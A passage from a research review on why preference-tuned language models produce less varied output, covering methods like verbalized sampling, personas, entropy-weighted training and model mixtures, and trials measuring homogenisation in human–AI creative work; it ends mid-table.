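A different explanation concerns how the penalised objective measures distance from its target. Training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which penalises a model heavily for giving answers that the target makes very unlikely, but only lightly for leaving out some of the target's answers. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity in reasoning models to this "mode-seeking" tendency. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, however, that the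 tendency matters only if the model cannot represent the target. A flexible enough model reaches the same target whichever way one measures the distance, so it will be narrow if the target is narrow.

The disagreement is partly about how flexible language models are. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes the case where a model can't reach the target exactly. In that case, when $\beta$ is small, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the starting model, and training drifts towards models that reliably give valid answers but cover few of the possible ones. Both sources of narrowing could easily operate at once.

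### Collapse along the way

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that training can narrow a model's output more than its target requires. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Because the rewards are equal, the target keeps the starting ratio between the two numbers. But in all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of $\beta$, the model ended up writing only one number, mostly 1, which it had favoured from the start. Unless the starting model hardly ever wrote 2, these runs lost more variety than the target required.

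Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason. They reduce the problem to a choice among a fixed list of answers, each with its own adjustable score, and leave out the KL penalty. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be its reward minus the average reward at that moment. When training follows the steepest path to a higher average reward,

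$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The model learns only from answers it generates, and it generates common answers more often, so the effect of training on each answer is multiplied by that answer's probability. Common answers therefore gain probability faster than equally good rare ones.

Suppose two good answers, each with a reward of 1, start with probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a bad answer with a reward of 0 starts at 40%. Solving the equation shows that when the bad answer has fallen to 1%, the good ones are at 88% and 11%. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to about 8, even though they are equally good. When the bad answer is down to 0.1%, the ratio is about 23.

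As bad answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1, both values of $a$ approach zero, and the drift slows down. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the drift when they describe it as exponential growth that nothing in the objective can stop. If every answer were equally good from the start, there would be no systematic drift. Their proof also has little bearing on training with a substantial KL penalty, which pulls the ratio back towards its starting value, and they accept that such a penalty softens the collapse. The argument is strongest when $\beta$ is tiny and the model initially gives many bad answers.

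They illustrate this with a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model trained with a standard method reached both early on, then settled almost entirely on the one with more paths. When they divided each reward by how often the model reached that destination, it kept reaching both. Something similar might happen with stories, since a plot that a model can write in many slightly different ways earns more total reward than an equally good plot with fewer versions.

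It is less clear how far such collapse goes in a full-sized training run. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, which suggests that collapse is not inevitable. However, the models had not been rewarded for many of the tasks in that comparison, such as writing stories.

### Where the theory stops

All these formulas take the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as given, so they cannot explain variety lost before preference tuning begins. In Olmo's Think line, for example, supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of the model's variety. We also cannot tell from the optimum of RLHF whether the fine-tuning examples passed on the narrowness of other preference-tuned assistants.

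Real training may also never reach the optimum. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and a model has to generalise from the prompts in its training data to prompts that no rater saw. If DPO had brought Olmo 3 to the optimum for a $\beta$ of 0.1 or below, it would probably have removed much more than a tenth to a third of the remaining variety wherever raters had even mild preferences. The formulas therefore predict the direction of the change better than its size. They correctly imply that a smaller $\beta$ or a stronger shared taste should make output narrower, but nobody could have used them to calculate how much the diversity of Olmo's stories fell.

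The formulas also leave out what users do. $\pi^*$ describes a model's answers to one fixed prompt, but people word their requests differently, ask for alternatives and rewrite what they get. In the 60–40 example, two users who accept the first answer match 97% of the time. If each has a 50% chance of discarding it and writing something entirely their own, both keep it only a quarter of the time, and they match 24% of the time. A change in what people do with a suggestion can affect how often they match as much as a tenfold change in $\beta$.

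## Making model output more varied: methods and measured results

People can make a model's output more varied without retraining it by changing how the software picks each word or what the prompt asks for. Developers can also change the training, or use a tuned model and its base version to generate different parts of a text. Most of these methods increase variety by at least one measure. The studies below sampled models without users, so it is harder to tell which methods would make a population's ideas more varied.

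### Temperature

At each step a model gives every possible next token $w$ a probability $p(w)$, and the software draws one. The temperature $t$ changes the odds before the draw:

$$p_t(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/t}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/t}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common, and a temperature near 0 makes the software take the likeliest token nearly every time.

The usable temperature range is narrow. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o propose new products for students at different temperatures. Diversity, $1 - S$, rose from 0.618 at a temperature of 0 to 0.679 at 1, which is below the 0.773 for students' own ideas. Above 1, the output often turned into nonsense.

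Raising the temperature can add many errors while barely increasing variety. In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer one answer and the tuned model gives it 98.3% of the time. If a single token determines the answer, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 lowers that share only to 94.8%. If at another point in the text one sensible word has a probability of 99.9% and a thousand absurd words split the remaining 0.1% equally, the same change raises the absurd words' combined probability to about 5%. In a text with a hundred such points, the chance of at least one absurd word rises from 10% to 99%.

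In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a small model tuned with DPO and sampled at a temperature of 1.4 began a story about a doctor and her sibling, but the text then broke down into non-words and fragments of computer code.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that simple changes to sampling or prompts were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. Later work on prompts has had more success. The best-known technique is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias. The user requests several answers with a probability for each, for example:

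> Suggest five plots for a short story set at a lighthouse, and state how probable each one is. Pick them at random from all the plots you could suggest.

The reasoning is that a tuned model gives its most typical response to any request, so a request for one joke produces a stock joke, while a request for a range of jokes produces a range. To get more unusual answers, the user can ask for only those with a probability below 0.10.

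The user then draws one plot at random. Suppose the five plots come back with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. A random number between 0 and 1 selects the first plot if it is below 0.40, the second if it is between 0.40 and 0.65, and so on, so 0.71 selects the third. The draw should happen outside the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a tuned model by instructing it to answer according to stated probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model gave the same answer in over 94% of calls for every set of probabilities that allowed more than one answer.

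Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. For poems, stories and jokes, it gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a plain request, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, as scored by another model, but less so in larger models. A version in which the model reasoned before listing its answers raised the quality of larger models' output.

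They also tested verbalized sampling after each stage of training on Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. The base model's poems had a diversity of 45.4%. With a plain request, diversity fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so preference tuning removed about half of the remaining diversity, a larger share than in either line of Olmo 3. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed near 30% throughout. The tuned model evidently still had much of the variety, but a plain request did not bring it out.

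The probabilities themselves may matter less than the list. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list accounts for over 90% of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When asked for up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possibilities with probabilities and 92.4% without them, but GPT-4o covered 87.2% with them and 92.8% without.

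### Asking for something different

An even simpler method is to add one sentence to the prompt. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make each response stand out from others the same task might produce. The tasks were eight-sentence stories, slogans and new uses for everyday objects. They collected 150 answers to each prompt in separate calls, so no answer could depend on the others.

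The extra sentence raised the mean distance in meaning by 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude, and used about 10% more tokens. These gains are modest, but the comparison prompt already asked for a novel response. Quality scores rose by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. This result is less convincing because the scoring was automatic, and the score for slogans counted phrases that recurred within the set, which measures variety more than quality.

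Ibrahim and colleagues got better results by having the model plan first. In one call, the model named five broad directions for the task, and the software then requested 30 answers in each. Combining planning with the extra sentence gave the best balance of diversity, quality and cost.

### Prompting strategies ranked against people

Terwiesch and colleagues compared a wider set of strategies with unaided people on one task, which was to think of a physical product for college students that could sell for under $50. They used GPT-4o for every strategy, and in most conditions drew 100 ideas at random from a pool of 2,000.

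| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| A random student persona for each session | 0.757 |
| A problem chosen by a student, with a new solution from the model | 0.739 |
| A random design constraint for each session | 0.735 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet before the request | 0.686 |
| Plain request | 0.679 |
| One idea from each separate session | 0.452 |

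The ranking is by diversity alone. A persona is a character the model has to adopt, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Personas closed about 83% of the diversity gap between the plain request and the students. Constraints, such as having to fold flat into an envelope, closed about 60%. The step-by-step prompt had the model draft ten ideas, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then write them out. It closed only a fifth of the gap.

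The added material has to be relevant to the task, since sonnets hardly helped. Strange personas, such as time travellers and sentient clouds, moved the ideas further from people's, but those ideas clustered together and were less varied overall than the ones from ordinary student personas. Telling the model twice to make existing ideas bolder reduced diversity to 0.575, compared with 0.679 for a plain request, partly because the model added a scent to many of the products.

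People came first in this ranking, but another experiment shows that they don't always. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked each person and each GPT-4o session for ten fitness product ideas. They sorted every idea by its market, the psychological need it serves and its physical form, then counted the distinct combinations in sets of 83 people or 83 sessions.

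| Source of the ideas | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 85 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 152 |
| People given the same steps | 184 |
| People, plain request | 196 |
| GPT-4o, personas and step-by-step prompt | 240 |

Deng and colleagues use a different measure from Terwiesch and colleagues. They argue that embeddings exaggerate the gap between people and models, since a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope score as similar when both descriptions mention sensors and an app. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the gap in student products remained after rephrasing. Two differences in procedure probably matter more. Terwiesch and colleagues never combined personas with the step-by-step prompt, and they spread 20 personas over 2,000 ideas, whereas Deng and colleagues gave every session its own persona. Deng and colleagues leave open how the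 extra variety relates to usefulness, so it is still unknown whether more varied ideas are less useful.

### Changing the training objective

Prompting leaves the narrow model as it is. A developer can instead change what training rewards. Slocum and colleagues start from the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It can be written as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

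The cross-entropy, $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is high when the tuned model gives answers that the starting model would rarely give. The entropy, $H(\pi)$, is high when the tuned model spreads its answers widely. Ordinary tuning weights both by $\beta$. Their method gives the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

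In the 60–40 example, the optimum now gives the two answers in the ratio $1.5^{1/\alpha}$ to 1. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1, the value in ordinary tuning, to 0.2 lowers the first answer's share from 98.3% to 88%. At $\alpha = 1$ the share is 60%, which matches the raters.

Raising $\alpha$ works like a temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens, so a garbled story stays less likely than a good one, however many chances there are for a wrong word. Slocum and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B this way and generated 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. Stories from ordinary DPO kept repeating the same doctor's name and family relationship. With $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$, both varied more, and the text contained far fewer non-words than DPO's at a temperature of 1.4. Quality still fell when $\alpha$ was large. The variety may also be shallow,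 because the relative is gravely ill in both of the stories they print from the new method.

Other methods work through the training examples. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a group of methods that teach a model to prefer answers that are both rare and good, including diverse preference optimization (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025). In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) train models to write stories that are further apart in embedding space when given the same prompt.

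### A training method step by step

Ordinary preference tuning takes no account of how often the model repeats an answer. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, correct this by scoring each story against others the model writes for the same prompt. Their method, DivLM, has five steps:

1. **Train the base model on fiction.** They used 18 million tokens from novels and stories.
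2. **Restore part of the post-training.** They subtracted the base model's weights from those of the finished assistant and added 60% of the difference to the fiction-trained model. Adding all of it left too little variety to build on, and adding under half left the model unable to write usable stories reliably.
3. **Generate ten stories for each of 3,000 prompts**, without showing the model its other attempts.
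4. **Score each story.** A story earns up to 1 point for quality, depending on whether it follows the prompt, reaches an ending and avoids comments about itself. If it passes at least two of these three checks, it can earn up to 1 more for being different in genre, tone, style and names.
5. **Reinforce the stories that beat their group's average.** The model becomes more likely to write stories like those.

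The genre score is an example of the fourth step. There are nine genres, so ten stories are as evenly spread as possible when eight genres appear once and one appears twice. Suppose seven of the ten stories are romances and the other three are a fantasy, a horror story and a mystery. Seven romances is five more than the nearest ideal count, 2, and the largest possible excess is eight, so each romance scores $1 - 5/8 = 0.375$. The other three stories each score 1. If the model starts writing mostly horror, horror stories will score lower.

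Recurring names lower a story's score even more. If a story has two names, one unique and one that appears in seven of the ten stories, its score for names is about 0.13.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 new prompts. The distances range from 0 to 1, with 1 for opposite vectors, so they are half the size of those reported elsewhere.

| Version | Average on basic quality checks | Mean distance between stories |
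|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.92 | 0.125 |
| After steps 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.174 |
| Finished DivLM | 0.99 | 0.226 |
| Method of Chung and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.236 |
| Stories by people | – | 0.297 |

The original assistant's stories had 42% as much variety as the human stories, and DivLM's had 76%. On a second model, Gemma 2 9B, the share rose from 42% to 60%. The reward did not include embedding distance, the measure of variety, so the gain isn't just a result of training on the metric.

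The method of Chung and colleagues produced slightly more embedding distance but hardly ever a finished story. Human judges rated its quality at 1.8 out of 5, against 4.0 for DivLM, and its diversity at 3.0, against 3.9. Broken text can evidently score as varied when diversity is measured with an embedding model. However, a rival team ran this test on its own data, so the results may not reflect how well the method can work.

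Two further experiments help explain the result. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos applied the reward directly to the finished assistant, the average diversity score rose only from 0.38 to 0.45, compared with 0.71 for the full method. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally. When they rewarded embedding distance instead of variety in genre, tone, style and names, distance rose to 0.230, but the stories became less varied in style than the original assistant's.

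### Combining models

Another approach is to generate text with a base model and a tuned model together, because the base model's output is more varied and the tuned model's is of higher quality. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, first compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Ten replies from the base version fell into an average of 8.13 groups with distinct meanings, while ten from the tuned version fell into 2.58. A scoring model rated the quality of the base version's replies at 1.28 and the tuned version's at 7.62.

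Their system chooses between the base model and the tuned model at every word. In one version, the tuned model writes function words such as "and" or "if". For other words, the base model chooses when its most likely next word falls below a set probability, a sign that many continuations are plausible. Otherwise the tuned model chooses. When a user asks where to go on a summer trip, the base model might supply the place and the tuned model most of the sentence around it. Raising the threshold lets the base model write more of the text.

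Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Olmo 2 7B. Its best version did 21.3% better than the strongest training-free alternative on a joint measure of diversity and quality. The method needs the base model, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial assistant whose developer keeps that model private. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) avoids running two models by training one to mark where it should switch to base-like writing. It reports gains in creativity without a loss of quality on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

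Pooling ideas from several finished assistants needs no special access. Terwiesch and colleagues pooled product ideas from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The pool's diversity was 0.763, compared with an average of 0.736 for the four models separately, and was not significantly lower than the diversity of people's ideas. But GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 0.756, so choosing a good single model raised diversity nearly as much as pooling.

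### Variety within a list and variety across users

A varied list helps the person who reads it. It helps the population only if different people end up with different items. Suppose everyone who uses an assistant agrees on which ideas are better, and each person hands in one:

| What each user receives | How the user chooses | Chance that two users hand in the same idea |
|---|---|---|
| The same single idea | No choice | 100% |
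| The same five ideas | Takes the best | 100% |
| The same five ideas | Draws one at random | 20% |
| Five ideas drawn at random from 50 | Takes the best | 6% |
| One idea drawn at random from 50 | No choice | 2% |

Each user's list is far more varied in the second row than in the first, but collective diversity stays at zero. In the last two rows, people with similar tastes end up with the same idea more often when they choose from a longer list than when each receives a single random idea. This is because a longer list is more likely to include a favourite they share.

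Common ways of scoring diversity can miss this. In their tests of creative writing, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers to each prompt as six lists of five and averaged over all 435 pairs. If the model had returned the same five unrelated stories every time, 360 of those pairs would still have contained two different stories, and the score would have been 83% of the maximum. Their results don't suggest that this happened, but they could not have ruled it out from the score. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* similarly criticizes some existing methods for giving the same kind of creativity to everyone who asks similar questions.

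The experiment by Deng and colleagues separates variety within a list from variety between lists. Within a list, GPT-4o's ideas were as varied as a person's, and each further idea added about one new category for both. Their lists differed in where they started. The table shows how many of the 28 categories the first ideas from ten people or ten GPT-4o sessions covered, compared with the three that ten identical ideas would cover.

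| Source of the first ideas | Categories covered |
|---|---|
| People | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.2 |

The newer model's first ideas were close to identical, which matters because many users may take the first decent suggestion. For the student products, GPT-4o's ideas were also less diverse when each session produced a single idea (0.452) than when the ideas came from anywhere in long lists (0.679).

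Personas moved the starting points apart but made each list slightly narrower, while the step-by-step prompt broadened each list without moving the starting points. Either may help a company that reads a thousand ideas and develops one. The starting points matter more when a thousand people each ask for help with a story. The sentence that Ibrahim and colleagues added and the group reward in DivLM both act on separate answers to the same request, which is what separate users receive.

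Someone also has to assign the personas and planned directions. If every user asked for five directions and followed the most promising one, they could all choose the same one. Users also can't be relied on to pick varied personas. When Deng and colleagues used famous fitness entrepreneurs as personas, 99 sessions produced 164 combinations, compared with 208 for ordinary people chosen at random. A developer could assign a random persona behind the scenes, but a user who wants the best idea has little reason to do so, or to pick at random from a list instead of taking their favourite.

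## Trials with people of more varied assistants and other ways of working

Giving different users different starting ideas should keep their work varied, unless they develop those ideas into similar stories. Several trials have tested this with people. Others left the assistant unchanged but divided the work differently, for instance by having a person supply the idea and a model polish it.

### Plots from ten personas

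Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with more varied plots. They had a model invent ten characters who differed in culture, way of thinking, taste in books and other traits. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots in the style of each character, all about an adventure on another planet. The most distinctive was Carlos, a Caribbean comedy lover, whose travellers have to talk to aliens through inflatable balloon animals. For comparison, Wan and Kalman ran one of Doshi and Hauser's plain requests 30 times.

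| Pairs of plots | Mean similarity (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| From the plain request | 91.0 |
| From the same persona | 87.4 |
| From different personas | 82.9 |

The gap between 91.0 and 82.9 reflects more than the effect of personas. GPT-4 wrote the plain plots one per request, while GPT-4o wrote the persona plots in lists of 31, and a model writing a list can avoid repeating itself. The gap between the same persona and different personas better isolates the effect of personas, because one model wrote all those plots in the same way.

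In the trial, 100 people in the United Kingdom each wrote a story, and Wan and Kalman analysed 97 of the stories. Writers in two of the three arms could request plots, which the software drew at random from the pool of 300. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published p-values.

| Arm | Stories | Similarity to the group's average story | Change from no plots (95% interval) | Change in Doshi and Hauser's trial |
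|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plots | 32 | 90.59 | – | – |
| One plot | 33 | 90.10 | −0.49 (−1.43 to 0.45) | +0.87 |
| Up to five plots | 32 | 90.23 | −0.36 (−1.31 to 0.60) | +0.72 |

Stories in both assisted arms were slightly more varied than the unaided ones, but about 32 stories per arm are too few to establish that assisted writing is as varied as unaided writing. In the one-plot arm, the data are compatible with a rise in similarity half as large as Doshi and Hauser's. One analysis, which used every pair of stories, found the one-plot stories significantly more varied (p = 0.019). But it treats a story's effect when it comes first in a pair as unrelated to its effect when it comes second, and so underestimates the error. A comparison that used one average per story gave p = 0.064.

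A bigger gap in the design is that nobody in the trial received uniform plots, so the claim that varied plots prevented homogenisation depends on a comparison with different people in Doshi and Hauser's earlier experiment. That comparison favours varied plots, since the two one-plot effects differ by 1.36 points, about 2.6 standard errors. But it would be misleading if more of the "unaided" writers in the later trial had secretly used AI, which would have made their stories more alike. Wan and Kalman excluded the stories of three who admitted to it. Nobody rated the stories' quality either, so the trial can't show whether writers kept the individual gain.

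### One model against a mixture

Nguyen and colleagues ran the missing comparison, testing uniform and varied assistance in the same study. People wrote hypotheses or very short stories in one of several modes, each with two versions. In the first, everyone's assistant was Qwen3. In the second, the software picked one of five models at random for each piece of work and gave that model a random persona, such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington. The study collected about 50 works per task in each of 11 settings, for a total of 4,400.

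The table shows how much the mixture raised collective diversity when everyone used the assistant. Each gain is a fraction of the diversity of people working alone, so 0.14 means 14% of that diversity.

| Who does what | Gain from the mixture, hypotheses | Gain from the mixture, stories |
|---|---|---|
| The user copies the AI's answer | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| The person drafts, the AI finalises | 0.14 | 0.18 |
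| The person gives ideas, the AI writes | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| The AI drafts, the person finalises | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| The AI gives ideas, the person writes | −0.02 | 0.08 |

The mixture helped most when people did the least work. When the AI gave ideas and people wrote, it had little lost variety to restore, because even with Qwen3 alone that mode produced hypotheses more varied than those of unaided people and stories only slightly less varied. When people gave the ideas and Qwen3 wrote, the results were less varied in both domains, which suggests that who wrote the final text mattered more than who had the first idea.

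Personas and extra models each increased diversity. For copied answers, adding personas to Qwen3 raised diversity by 0.24 for hypotheses and 0.31 for stories, and adding the other four models raised it by a further 0.20 and 0.15. In the two modes where a person contributed but the AI wrote the final text, the extra models increased diversity more than the personas did. According to Nguyen and colleagues, whether the mixture lowers quality or requires more effort depends on the mode, the domain and the adoption rate.

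A smaller study by the same team measured more directly how close each arrangement came to the human level. It used two of the hypothesis tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the single model and ten open models with personas as the mixture. Three people took sets of 20 answers and grouped those that expressed the same hypothesis.

| Source of the answers | Diversity relative to people alone | Distinct hypotheses among 20 answers |
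|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.00 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, copied | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Mixture, copied | 0.95 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 gives ideas, people write | 0.98 | 7.7 |
| Mixture gives ideas, people write | 1.05 | 8.5 |

Each row is based on only two sets of 20 answers, so the differences among the higher scores could easily be due to chance, but the drop to fewer than two hypotheses is far too large for that. The sorting also supports the automatic measure, whose scores correlated at 0.98 with the number of groups people found.

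### When people can decline the assistant

Nguyen and colleagues also let people choose whether to use an assistant, to check whether mixing assisted and unaided works is a fair shortcut for studying adoption. Fifty people per mode saw a short description of the hypothesis tasks, then accepted or declined help from GPT-5.4. The results below include the people who declined, and 1.00 is the level of people working alone.

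| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to finalise | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas to write from | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Diversity was within 0.03 of the value predicted from mixing in every mode, so the shortcut seems sound for estimating diversity. It was less accurate for quality, which was lower than predicted each time. The more of the work the assistant did, the better and quicker the results were, but the less they differed.

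Nguyen and colleagues also model how strongly an assistant shapes joint work. They treat a co-written text as the model's own output with probability $\lambda$ and as an unaided person's work otherwise. If a share $x$ of people use the assistant, the population then behaves as if a share $m = \lambda x$ copied its output, and the adoption formula applies with $m$ in place of $x$. In settings not used for fitting, a version with two fitted constants predicted diversity with an average error of 0.016, compared with 0.031 for a formula based only on the adoption rate.

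Suppose half the population uses an assistant and its influence is also a half, so $m = 0.25$. The formula then gives a weight of 0.375 to the average difference between the model's output and unaided work, and only 0.0625 to the diversity of the model's own output. Making the assistant's ideas less like people's would therefore raise collective diversity six times as much as making them less like one another by the same amount. Variety in the model's own output matters more only when $m$ exceeds two thirds, so mixing models and personas may matter most when nearly everyone uses an assistant and few people edit its output.

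### Two assistants with different roles

Another way to vary the help is to give each person two assistants. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested this in a writing experiment, reported in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. Participants had about five minutes for each of two essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some worked alone, and some had one assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, that commented on the draft as they wrote. A third group had both models at once, with different jobs. On the argumentative essay, for example, one model raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence.

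| | Alone | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in essay quality (scale 1 to 5) | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |

Essays written with one assistant had significantly more similar key points than essays people wrote alone (p = 0.033). With two assistants, similarity was almost back to the unaided level, and most of the gain in quality remained. A language model scored the essays, but its scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings on a sample.

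The direct comparison between one assistant and two gave p = 0.065, which is weaker evidence than the pattern suggests. The experiment also changed the number of assistants, the number of models and the roles all at once, so we can't tell which of them helped. Kumar and colleagues recruited 419 people and kept 247, excluding the rest mainly for automated or careless responses. If the three groups lost different kinds of people, the comparison is no longer strictly randomized.

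Two assistants were also harder to work with. People in that group were the most likely to report feeling overwhelmed or confused, and one found it distracting when comments from ChatGPT and then Claude appeared beside the essay. Compared with people who had a single assistant, the group found the help less useful but felt more confident about writing alone in future.

### AI ideas and AI polishing

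Dividing the work differently can also protect variety without changing the model. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through their most boring class. Each answer had two parts, "It feels like" and "This is because". About half of the writers were native English speakers.

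One group had no AI. In the AI-ideas group, GPT-4o offered five complete metaphors with explanations before the person wrote anything. In the polishing group, people wrote their own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then offered five explanations for it. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the others in its group, so a lower number means more variety.

| Group | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
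|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI polishing | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI ideas narrowed both pools, and the advantage that non-native speakers had when they wrote alone was no longer detectable. Polishing had no significant effect on the metaphors.

That null result follows almost directly from the design. In the polishing group, people finished their metaphor before they saw any suggestion, so the text being compared contained no AI contribution. (For non-native speakers, the appendix prints the same instructions to the model in both AI groups, which include offering metaphors. This may be a copying error, since their metaphors stayed nearly as varied as the unaided ones.)

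When Dong and Yakura compared metaphors together with their explanations, however, similarity among native speakers rose by 0.046 with polishing and by 0.028 with AI ideas, and the two increases did not differ significantly. Dong and Yakura interpret this as a convergence of style. The ideas may have converged too, because the reason a dull class resembles a stalled lift, for example, is arguably part of the idea. Polishing preserves what the person has already decided, but anything that comes after can still converge.

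The individual gains followed the opposite pattern. A separate group of 351 people rated the answers on scales from 0 to 100 without knowing how they were written. For native speakers, AI ideas raised ratings of novelty and surprise by 4.8 points, and polishing raised them by 2.9. Neither kind of help had a detectable effect on these ratings for non-native speakers. AI ideas improved ratings of the fit and explanation of their metaphors by 3.7 points, but the 1.5-point gain from polishing could be due to chance. Non-native speakers who wanted higher ratings would therefore have a reason to use the AI's ideas, even though their group contributed the most variety without them.

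Non-native speakers in the AI groups could also talk to the assistant in their own language and have it translate the result. The 84 who did so wrote the most varied metaphors (0.421, against 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.442 for native speakers; lower scores mean more variety). But they chose the language themselves, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

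### How finished the suggestion is

AI ideas narrowed the range of metaphors in Dong and Yakura's trial, but in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who wrote from AI ideas produced work about as varied as that of people working alone. The results may differ because the two experiments supplied different kinds of ideas. Dong and Yakura's participants saw finished answers that they could submit unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues had the model suggest phrases of three to five words, from which people had to build a hypothesis or a story themselves.

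That fits Anderson and colleagues' explanation of their cryptic cards, which people also had to interpret for themselves. No trial has yet tested this properly by offering the same ideas at several levels of completeness.

### Can simulated people supply the variety?

Dong and Yakura also tried replacing their writers with three models, which wrote metaphors using personas based on each participant's background (age, education, income, political views and so on). Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the one that AI ideas had narrowed. The most varied simulated pool, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 75% as diverse as the pool from people working without AI.

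Diversity increased when the personas of non-native speakers wrote in their own languages, but not enough to reach the human range. Higher temperatures also increased diversity, but the gains levelled off below that range. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 exceeded that plateau, and about one word in seven of its output was then gibberish.

This result is much worse than the 0.95 that a mixture of models and personas reached in the smaller study by Nguyen and colleagues. This may be partly because Dong and Yakura used one model at a time. Their personas may also have given the models little to work with. Knowing a person's income bracket barely helps a model guess what a boring class would remind them of, whereas knowing that they love crime novels helps more. The tasks and measures also differed, so the failure is stronger evidence of the limits of demographic personas than of a limit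 on what models can do.

### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

An assistant can also hold back its own ideas and ask about the user's. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested this with 486 people who had to find new uses for car parts such as cameras, screens and lights. All the assistants used GPT-4.1:

- **Questions.** The person gave an idea. The model mentioned a relevant fact, then an analogy from another field, and asked each time how it might inspire a new version. The person picked the most original version, and the model asked further questions to develop it.
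- **Suggestions.** The model offered three variations on the person's idea and later three ways to make it more useful. The person revised the text.
- **Rewriting.** The person gave an idea of at most ten words, and the model turned it into a fuller and more original one.
- **Plain chatbot.** People used the model however they liked.

One participant in the question group first suggested using car cameras for video calls. After the model responded that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the participant moved on to using them to detect threats for personal security.

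| Group | Diversity | Quality (1 to 7) | Mental effort (0 to 100) | Sense of ownership (1 to 7) |
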